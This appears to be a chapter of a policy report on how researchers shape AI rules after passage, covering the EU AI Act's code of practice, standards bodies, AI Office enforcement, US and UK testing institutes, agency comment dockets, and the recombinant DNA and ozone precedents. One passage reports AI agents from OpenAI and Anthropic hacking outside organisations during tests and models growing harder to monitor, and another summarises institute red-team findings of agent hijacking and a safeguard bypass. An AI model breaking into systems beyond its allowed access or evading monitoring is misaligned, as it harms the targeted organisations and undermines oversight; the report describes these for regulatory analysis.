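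Cimino said Anthropic had taken the harm threshold directly from California law, where it helps define the risks that a company must plan for. In the draft it became a condition for stopping a model, which is a much more demanding use. Baker Botts observed that no disclosed incident had caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. The power might still have applied, because the draft required an imminent risk of such harm and not the harm itself, but Commerce would have had to present a very severe case. Within about a year, a figure that California's legislators had settled on in a compromise had become a starting point for federal law, much as 10^26 had passed from an appendix into several statutes.

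Anthropic's June framework had said that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores, who had returned to the debate after losing his primary, argued that the draft failed this test. Mowshowitz collected Bores's and other reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. By 20 October, four days after the leak, Anthropic had conceded part of the point, calling its wording on state law "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the new text would leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

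The critics who won this concession were lawyers and advocates who had worked on earlier bills for two or three years and could find the weak clauses within a day. Their influence came from knowing the existing rules well, not from a new study of AI risk. It also depended on a leak, because Anthropic had shown the draft only to lawmakers.

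## Who decides the details after a law is passed

Critics of Anthropic's draft bill feared a federal law that only Congress could tighten. The EU's AI Act leaves much more for others to decide. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) describes the Act's abstract wording as a deliberate choice to keep the law flexible and avoid loopholes. Someone then had to define an adequate test or safeguard for a general-purpose model, which gave researchers a second chance to influence the rules.

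### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use, so it had no clear place for general-purpose systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, proposed an article exempting them. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) explains that a system that translates text or recognises images would fall outside the law unless somebody combined it with a high-risk use. One writer in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* still welcomed the proposed article, because an important government was considering rules for general AI for the first time.

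Other researchers attacked the exemption. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, wrote an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. According to Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022), she observed that the article targeted businesses that adapt or deploy a general model, downstream of the company that built it. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, suggested new wording for the definition and three articles. The AI Now Institute later published a brief against any exemption, which had more than 50 signatories. Its lead writers included Timnit Gebru, who is best known for work on bias, while the Future of Life Institute worries mostly about extreme risks. The two camps often disagree, but both wanted the law to reach the companies that build the models.

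Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had sought a weaker law while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. PYMNTS added in *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* that the company successfully argued against classing its general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022.

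ChatGPT appeared two months later. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the Council then proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle afterwards. The same organisation, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023) that both Parliament and the Council had postponed the subject. Parliament took it up that spring and adopted duties for foundation models in June.

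Industry had most of the access during the final negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) found that companies and their associations accounted for 66 percent of the meetings that members of Parliament held on AI in 2023, up from 56 percent in 2019 to 2022. The share was 86 percent for senior Commission officials. President Emmanuel Macron of France openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct.

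They did not get their way, and in December the negotiators agreed on a separate set of binding duties for general-purpose models. The meeting counts are therefore a poor predictor of the outcome, though we can't tell from them what anybody said or how much stricter the duties would otherwise have been. Companies did gain something, because the negotiators left the content of the duties to a code of practice that the companies could help write.

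It is hard to credit any one group of researchers. In July 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues* called for a new EU agency, the AI Office, that would consult civil society about planned releases. The EU now has an AI Office, but it is a department of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and Parliament had put a body of that name in its own text a month before the institute's proposal. ChatGPT probably did more than any paper to bring general-purpose models into the Act, but researchers had spent the previous year making sure that legislators who wanted to respond to it had clauses to choose from.

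### Thirteen people write a code

The Act gave the AI Office until May 2025 to get a code of practice finished. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Anderljung was a vice-chair for company governance, and Bommasani for transparency. All three had shaped the early debate in Britain and the United States.

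Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and the creative industries joined the opening meeting in September 2024. They could comment on three drafts.

| Version | Published | Time to comment | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 2 weeks | Outlines the duties; names large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 4 weeks, over Christmas | Adds detail and indicators for checking whether a company complies |
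| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Under 3 weeks | Cuts the text to 18 commitments; makes four risks compulsory and moves discrimination to a list for companies to consider |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | Merges the commitments into 12, of which 10 concern safety and security |

Discrimination was the clearest loss when the chairs chose which risks the Code would require companies to address. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected in March 2025 that a voluntary code should not narrow a law they had passed. The chairs had an argument for leaving discrimination off the mandatory list, since the Act reserves the systemic duties for harms that come with the most advanced capabilities, and much simpler systems can discriminate. The final Code asks companies to look for other systemic risks, but it names only four that they must always address. The Act is broader. When enforcement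 began, the Commission said that developers of the most advanced models must also address threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Research on discrimination could regain influence if the AI Office chooses to use that requirement.

Developers lobbied hard throughout. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, recounts that Meta attacked the second draft and that its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. The report concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. For example, developers attended separate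 workshops with the chairs, while most participants sent written comments.

That arrangement gave developers more influence, but it had a practical justification, because the chairs needed to know how companies test their models and nobody else could tell them. A developer could also refuse to sign, so its objections carried more weight than a professor's. But the chairs wrote the text, and they could ignore a large company's comment without having to outvote it.

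Most of the large developers eventually signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed nothing. A company that refuses to sign must still show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Before the Code was final, the European Commission said that signing might reduce a company's paperwork and serve as a benchmark for compliance.

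*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* credits the Act with a shift from reacting to technology to anticipating it, but questions whether the EU can enforce the rules, keep them up to date and claim democratic legitimacy for them. The concern about legitimacy applies with some force to the Code, because thirteen appointed experts settled matters that Parliament and the Council had argued over for months. The AI Office and the member states did, however, have to approve the result.

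### The slower route through standards

The Code may also be temporary. The Act lets developers rely on it only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty, so a regulator who disagrees must show why. No such standard covers general-purpose models yet. The first ones are for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and they show what researchers could face if a standards committee takes over the Code's subject.

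CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, set up the committee responsible, JTC 21, in 2021. Experts normally join through their own country's body. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. It is unsurprising that companies take part, since a standard that nobody can implement is useless, and consultants advise all kinds of clients. But if expertise on AI's harms decided who had a seat, one would expect nearly the reverse proportions.

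Some national standards bodies charge an annual fee for a seat and others don't, but the expert's time costs more. To take invented figures, suppose an expert spends half a day a week on drafts and attends four three-day meetings a year. That makes 26 + 12 = 38 working days a year, or 152 days over four years. At €500 a day, the organisation would spend €76,000, before travel. A company with thousands of employees would hardly notice that sum, but a small non-profit might have to give up a researcher's post.

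A university might not notice the money either, but it would notice its researchers publishing fewer papers. According to Dye, academics come to a subject early because they are rewarded for original research. Those rewards work against them on a standards committee, where members spend years negotiating documents that carry no authors' names.

The standards are also very late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that date, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, hoping to finish by the end of 2026. The Code took about nine months from its first meeting and was two months late. But the standards must suit thousands of companies and many kinds of product, whereas the Code's safety chapter concerns perhaps a dozen developers. The Code's chairs could also make decisions themselves, while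 a committee of national delegations has to reach broad agreement and then put the text to a vote.

The delay was one of the main reasons the EU gave for postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027. Researchers who missed the chance to shape the AI Act in 2023 therefore still had several years to influence what it would require of employers and hospitals, though few had the funding to do so.

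### The AI Office starts to ask questions

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order changes and impose fines. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, says the Office first used these powers on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. So copyright holders, who have no particular interest in catastrophic risk, were among the first to benefit from the new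 powers.

The safety requests soon concerned real events. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had hacked three organisations in similar circumstances. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in an interview with a German news agency that the Commission had sent binding requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*KI-Angriffe*).

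Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the questions to the two American companies. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question comes directly from safety research, and an official without technical advice could not have asked it or judged the answer.

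The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had fined nobody by then, and a spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

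Any case would depend on whether the Act covers the incidents, which is unsettled. The Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market, and the incidents happened during internal tests. But according to KultureGeek, Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them. If the Commission relies on that article, it will have to show what a competent developer would have done to contain its agents. Published research on containment would then be evidence of the standard that the company failed to meet, a far more direct use than most studies have.

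The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of Parliament the office employed over 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, which would be about four models for each of 40 people. The actual workload is lighter because a handful of developers build most of the models that matter, but each of those developers has more specialists than the unit does.

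Outside researchers make up part of the difference. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The Panel may formally alert the AI Office that a model poses a concrete risk, and the Office can respond with an evaluation. The Panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has studied extreme risks at Cambridge for over a decade. Its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has worked at The Future Society, the think tank that proposed tiers of duties in 2023. A separate Advisory Forum represents companies and civil society, and elected one co-chair from each side in November.

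Researchers outside these bodies have mostly pushed for bold action. Before August, a group of them and several civil society organisations wrote to the Commission, asking it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped to organise the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The familiar argument for influencing legislatures early may well apply to regulators too, since companies will learn from the first cases how much evidence the Office expects. But here it came from people with an obvious interest in being heard immediately.

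In a second letter, in November, The Future Society, two other groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as the amount of compute used or the results of evaluations. Checking a declared evaluation result requires being able to run the evaluation, which safety researchers know how to do.

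### Testing institutes that outlast a government

A permanent institute gives researchers a steadier way to influence policy than a code that takes nine months to draft. Britain and the United States each announced such an institute in November 2023. Both institutes test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, but they depend on companies for access.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
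|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Science and technology department | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | European Commission |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | A much smaller team | 36 to just over 40 working on safety in 2026 |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can demand it by law |
| Power over a developer | None | None | Orders, fines and, in the end, removal from the market |

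The British institute grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million to spend, and it recruited heavily from universities and AI companies. Congress initially set aside up to $10 million for the American institute. Even so, Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given the British institute access to models before release. By the end of that year, the two institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Access improved through negotiation and the institutes' growing reputation, but a company could still withdraw at any time.

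Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department also dropped "Safety", renaming its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It described the center as industry's main contact in government for testing and voluntary standards, and told it to assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American ones.

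The names changed more than the daily work did. Both institutes kept testing whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and their agreements with companies stayed in place. The US institute outlived the 2023 executive order that had led to it. A team with useful skills was harder to abolish than the order, at least once it was described in a way the new administration liked. Researchers who studied bias lost out from this change, since neither government would now want such findings from its institute.

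The best-documented case of an institute's tests changing a product involves ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US center had found two security flaws in it. Engineers had thought the flaws harmless on their own, but the testers combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent through text it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that the British institute had found a general method of getting past Anthropic's safeguards, which led the company to restructure part of them.

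Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which have good reason to publicise faults they fixed quickly. Both cases ended in a fix, but neither stopped a release or changed a rule. The leverage is real but limited, and it depends on the developer agreeing with the finding. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can compel a developer to act but has fewer people who could find such a flaw.

### What researchers send to American agencies

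The United States has no federal statute on frontier models for agencies to work out in detail, but its agencies have repeatedly asked the public for advice about AI. An agency that wants to make a rule must normally publish a proposal, accept written comments and consider them before it decides. Anyone can comment, and doing so takes only the time needed to write. If the formal channels favour organised industry, there should be evidence of it in the comments.

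For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 40 dockets, the public files on proposed rules or requests for information, from 10 federal agencies. They kept only those that dealt closely with AI and led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664.

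A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect, against a sample the researchers had annotated by hand. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, and compared groups of commenters, holding comment length constant. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table applies the researchers' ratios to that figure.

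| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles, compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 times (not significant) |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times |

A common fear is "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by submitting more technical material than anybody else can handle. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone do this, since businesses supplied less evidence than universities, civil society or government bodies, and relied mainly on websites. They also point out that this conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

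About 42 percent of the citations to research articles in comments to agencies were to preprints, which no journal or conference had yet reviewed. That share didn't differ reliably between groups. Around 44 percent of those preprints later passed peer review. Agencies that wait for peer review would miss much of the AI research that commenters consider relevant, but if they read preprints, some of those they read will never pass review.

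Over half of the 779 commenters tested cited their own organisation's work at least once, which complicates the picture of disinterested experts. But 38 of them, or 5 percent, produced 55 percent of all such citations. These 38 included thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. Tran and colleagues think any risk of information capture lies with a small set of organisations like these, not with industry as a whole.

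Tran and colleagues' method probably understates what companies send. They hold comment length constant, which makes sense for comparing citation habits, but information capture depends on volume. By their estimates, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, which is also the gap between universities and businesses at equal length. A company that writes twice as much as a professor therefore supplies about as many sources. The method also leaves out reports attached to comments, which is where a company would put a long technical study.

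Tran and colleagues also go further than their data when they call civil society groups "honest brokers" who widen the choices open to an agency. An advocate can cite 50 varied sources that all support one position, and the study didn't record which position a comment took or why it cited a source. They acknowledge this. They also couldn't measure whether any citation influenced a decision, partly because many of the dockets never led to a rule.

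In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules on all subjects, issued between 2017 and 2023, Alexander Love examined the passages where agencies cite the comments they received. Tran and colleagues report that, in his study, about two-thirds of those citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

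Even the remaining third may include tactical citations, in Weiss's sense. Still, comments that contain data and technical recommendations probably do better than others. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Tran and colleagues also cite, respondents said they valued such comments. Better data can help officials choose numbers they can defend in court.

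### Who stays for the details

At this stage, researchers gain influence if they can turn a general worry into a procedure that others can carry out. An official at the AI Office needs to know how to tell an adequate evaluation from a poor one. Papers that argue for evaluations in general were valuable in 2023, but that official no longer learns anything new from them.

Early reputation also helps. Bengio, Anderljung and Bommasani were all prominent in the debate before they helped to draft the Code, and the leaders of the Scientific Panel had worked on AI risk for years before it existed. Some of what looks like late influence therefore comes from early work. But these are the people the Commission chose, and there is no public list of equally qualified researchers who entered the debate in 2025 and were not given a role to compare them with.

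People who aren't paid for this work tend to leave. An academic who needs publications can spare two weeks to comment on a draft, but rarely four years for a committee. Small organisations face the same choice with less money. Researchers on discrimination had a particular difficulty, because the third draft of the Code and the British institute's new remit both gave their subject less priority within about a month of each other. This happened because the drafters had narrowed the scope, not because the researchers had lost an argument about evidence.

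Staying also limits what researchers can publish. According to the European Commission, developers now send their safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents to the AI Office through a confidential system. Researchers with access to those files know far more than colleagues outside, but they usually can't publish what they learn. Unless the AI Office or the institutes regularly release what they find, the public evidence that first persuaded legislators could become thinner just as officials' private evidence improves.

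## Rules built to be revised: recombinant DNA and the ozone layer

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so nobody can yet say whether researchers can keep their influence for decades over a binding AI rule. Two older cases give some idea. In the 1970s biologists wrote safety rules for genetic engineering, which the US government loosened as the danger came to seem smaller. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they later tightened those limits as the threat seemed more serious.

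### A pause, a vote and a set of guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that scientists have cut and joined together. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She mentioned the plan at a summer course (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. He telephoned Berg, and Mertz gave up the experiment.

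In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Nobody could enforce the request, but Berg and Singer write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that everyone observed it.

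The following February about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructed the meeting from tapes and interviews. Soon after the meeting he had become director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Specialists in each field worried that outsiders would restrict their work. On the third evening a panel of lawyers told them that some regulation was inevitable, explained their legal liability if somebody fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and by noon the next day nearly everyone had accepted it. About four people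 voted against it, including the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg.

The statement matched precautions to each experiment's estimated hazard. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories, and others were biological, such as weakened organisms that couldn't survive outside the lab. Berg and Singer concede that there were few data to support these judgements. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee nevertheless adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976 and set out four levels of laboratory. The lowest was for harmless organisms, and the highest required airlocks and protective clothing.

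### Scientists against legislation

The researchers who had raised the alarm then spent years trying to prevent a law. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH staff drafted the first and mildest, which would have temporarily overridden local rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes stronger proposals, including licences for laboratories and a complete halt to the research pending a risk assessment.

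Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission like the ones that regulated atomic energy. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an opinion piece from the time that was hostile to regulation, reports that 137 delegates at a 1977 scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing his bill. That summer biologists persuaded New York's governor to veto a restrictive state bill, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Watson campaigned against any legislation and regretted having supported the pause. Some universities wanted a federal law, mainly to escape local ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes university administrators lobbying in 1978 for a clause that would override local rules, much as AI companies now seek preemption.

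No bill reached the floor of either house in 1977 or 1978. The lobbying probably helped, but there were other reasons. Xconomy partly blames a feud between the chairs of a House committee and its subcommittee. According to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, the guidelines worked well enough to make a law seem less necessary.

### Loosening the guidelines

Fredrickson had insisted on guidelines partly because NIH could revise them more easily than a regulation. But the 1976 version contained no procedure for revision, and by 1978 it looked needlessly strict. That December, NIH added a procedure that required it to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the advisory committee met. The committee then discussed the proposal and the public's comments in an open session, and the NIH director decided.

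In January 1980 NIH relaxed the containment rules for much of the work with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of studies. It relaxed other requirements in November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether. About five years after NIH issued the first guidelines, they no longer covered most of the research they had been written for.

Several kinds of evidence supported this. Scientists concluded at a 1977 conference that K-12 was unlikely to become a dangerous gut bacterium. Biologists also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a foreign gene was less likely to work inside a bacterium than they had feared. No experiment had caused any known harm, and Berg and Singer later wrote of "literally millions of experiments" without incident. By the arithmetic used for the *Challenger* flights,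 if a million similar experiments cause no visible harm, the risk per experiment is unlikely to be above about 3 in a million.

Scientists may have kept their influence because the rules stayed soft, but the guidelines were more binding than their name suggests. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, NIH funded the vast majority of this research and could withhold its money from a laboratory that broke the guidelines. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, and Allan Campbell proposed making them a voluntary code. The following February the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. For university biologists, the rules were precise and enforceable but easy to change.

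A statute could also have been open to revision. Most of the 1977 bills would have applied the NIH guidelines to laboratories that NIH didn't fund. If Congress had left NIH free to revise the guidelines, scientists would have kept the same way of changing them. Without a law, private companies complied only by choice, although Johnson reports that most did.

The loosening also suited people who hoped to make money. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the mistake but kept working with the results for some weeks before destroying them. Genentech avoided the problem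 by synthesising its human insulin gene, because the guidelines mainly covered natural DNA from animals and viruses. Yi argues that commercial ambition helped bring about the relaxation. Both the evidence and commercial interests favoured looser rules, so we can't tell from this case whether the committee would have followed evidence that went against its members' interests.

### What Asilomar left out

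At the opening session, Baltimore excluded discussion of human genetic engineering and the use of the technique in weapons. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but they didn't. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that biologists should not decide alone. Participants received copies on the third morning but never formally discussed it.

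Many scholars have criticised Asilomar for treating the subject as only a question of whether a bacterium might escape and make people ill. The choice of question largely determined who could answer it, because molecular biologists were the obvious experts on that risk, but their opinions deserved no special weight on whether anyone should alter human genes or profit from them.

Berg and Singer reply that they left ethics out deliberately, because the meeting had only three and a half days, human applications were speculative and distant, and the danger to public health was urgent. Narrowing the agenda was a sensible way to reach agreement by lunchtime on the last day, but these reasons explain the omission of weapons less well. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks the discussion of that threat would have been better if Matthew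 Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, had been there.

The committee returned to the question of weapons in June 1982 and decided not to add a prohibition, because a 1972 international convention already banned biological weapons. It emerged later that the Soviet Union, a party to the convention, had been running a large secret weapons programme that included genetic engineering. An American funding rule could not have stopped that programme, but the case shows how easily a hard question can go unaddressed when each body assumes that another has dealt with it.

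### From a hypothesis to a treaty

The ozone case began in the same year as Berg's letter. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that the stability was dangerous, because it let CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them up there and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

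Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and reacts again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

Producers fought the idea. DuPont, the largest, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health through the ozone layer, and maintained that no such evidence existed. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. For a time, scientific estimates of the damage fell, which favoured the industry. Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

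In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. Scientists were still arguing over the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the negotiators based its limits on forecasts of global ozone loss rather than on the Antarctic hole.

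*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the ozone episode as a precedent for AI products that harm people who never chose to use them. By its dates, governments signed a treaty in 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and it took effect two years later. The treaty only halved the use of CFCs, and governments signed it before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international body to control advanced AI, simplifies this history to scientists discovering that CFCs were making a hole and governments agreeing to phase them out.

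### How the cuts tightened

These were the limits on the main CFCs in industrialised countries, measured against each country's use in 1986.

| Meeting | Cuts on the way | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% from mid-1993 | 50% cut from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | Complete phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | Complete phase-out from 1996 |

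If a country's use in 1986 counts as one unit, the Montreal schedule allowed it (3.5 × 0.8) + (7.5 × 0.5) = 6.55 units from 1995 to the end of 2005. London reduced that total to (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.15) = 1.45, and Copenhagen to 0.25. Within five years the parties had cut the permitted total by 96 percent, apart from exemptions for essential uses. Developing countries had later deadlines and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

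The Protocol itself provided for these revisions by requiring the parties to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third the technology and cost of replacing each chemical. Engineers from companies that used the chemicals sat on the technology panel, so the parties could learn which uses had a workable substitute.

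The parties can then tighten the limits on any chemical already in the treaty through a procedure called adjustment. They try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. The decision takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

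Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many products because they spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Phasing them down took an amendment to the Protocol. The parties agreed to this Kigali Amendment in October 2016 and it took effect in January 2019, but more than 20 of the Protocol's 198 parties have yet to ratify it. By contrast, in 2007 the parties needed only an adjustment to move developing countries' deadline for giving up an older group of substitutes from 2040 to 2030. Governments had agreed in advance that others could outvote them on timing, but not on which chemicals the treaty covered.

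### Scientists or substitutes?

The political scientist Peter Haas explained the treaty using the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, an understanding of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a preferred policy. Such a network has the most influence when officials are uncertain and need help interpreting the problem. In a 1992 article on CFCs, Haas argued that atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials in the US government and the UN Environment Programme formed an epistemic community. They agreed on the danger and held posts from which they could act on it.

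A rival explanation gives more weight to companies. DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could produce them in about five years if there were a market, and it supported international limits. American producers already expected rules at home, and a treaty would impose similar limits on their European competitors. It would also replace a cheap chemical that anyone could make with newer ones that large companies could sell at a higher price. On this view, scientists succeeded because they asked for something the leading producer could afford.

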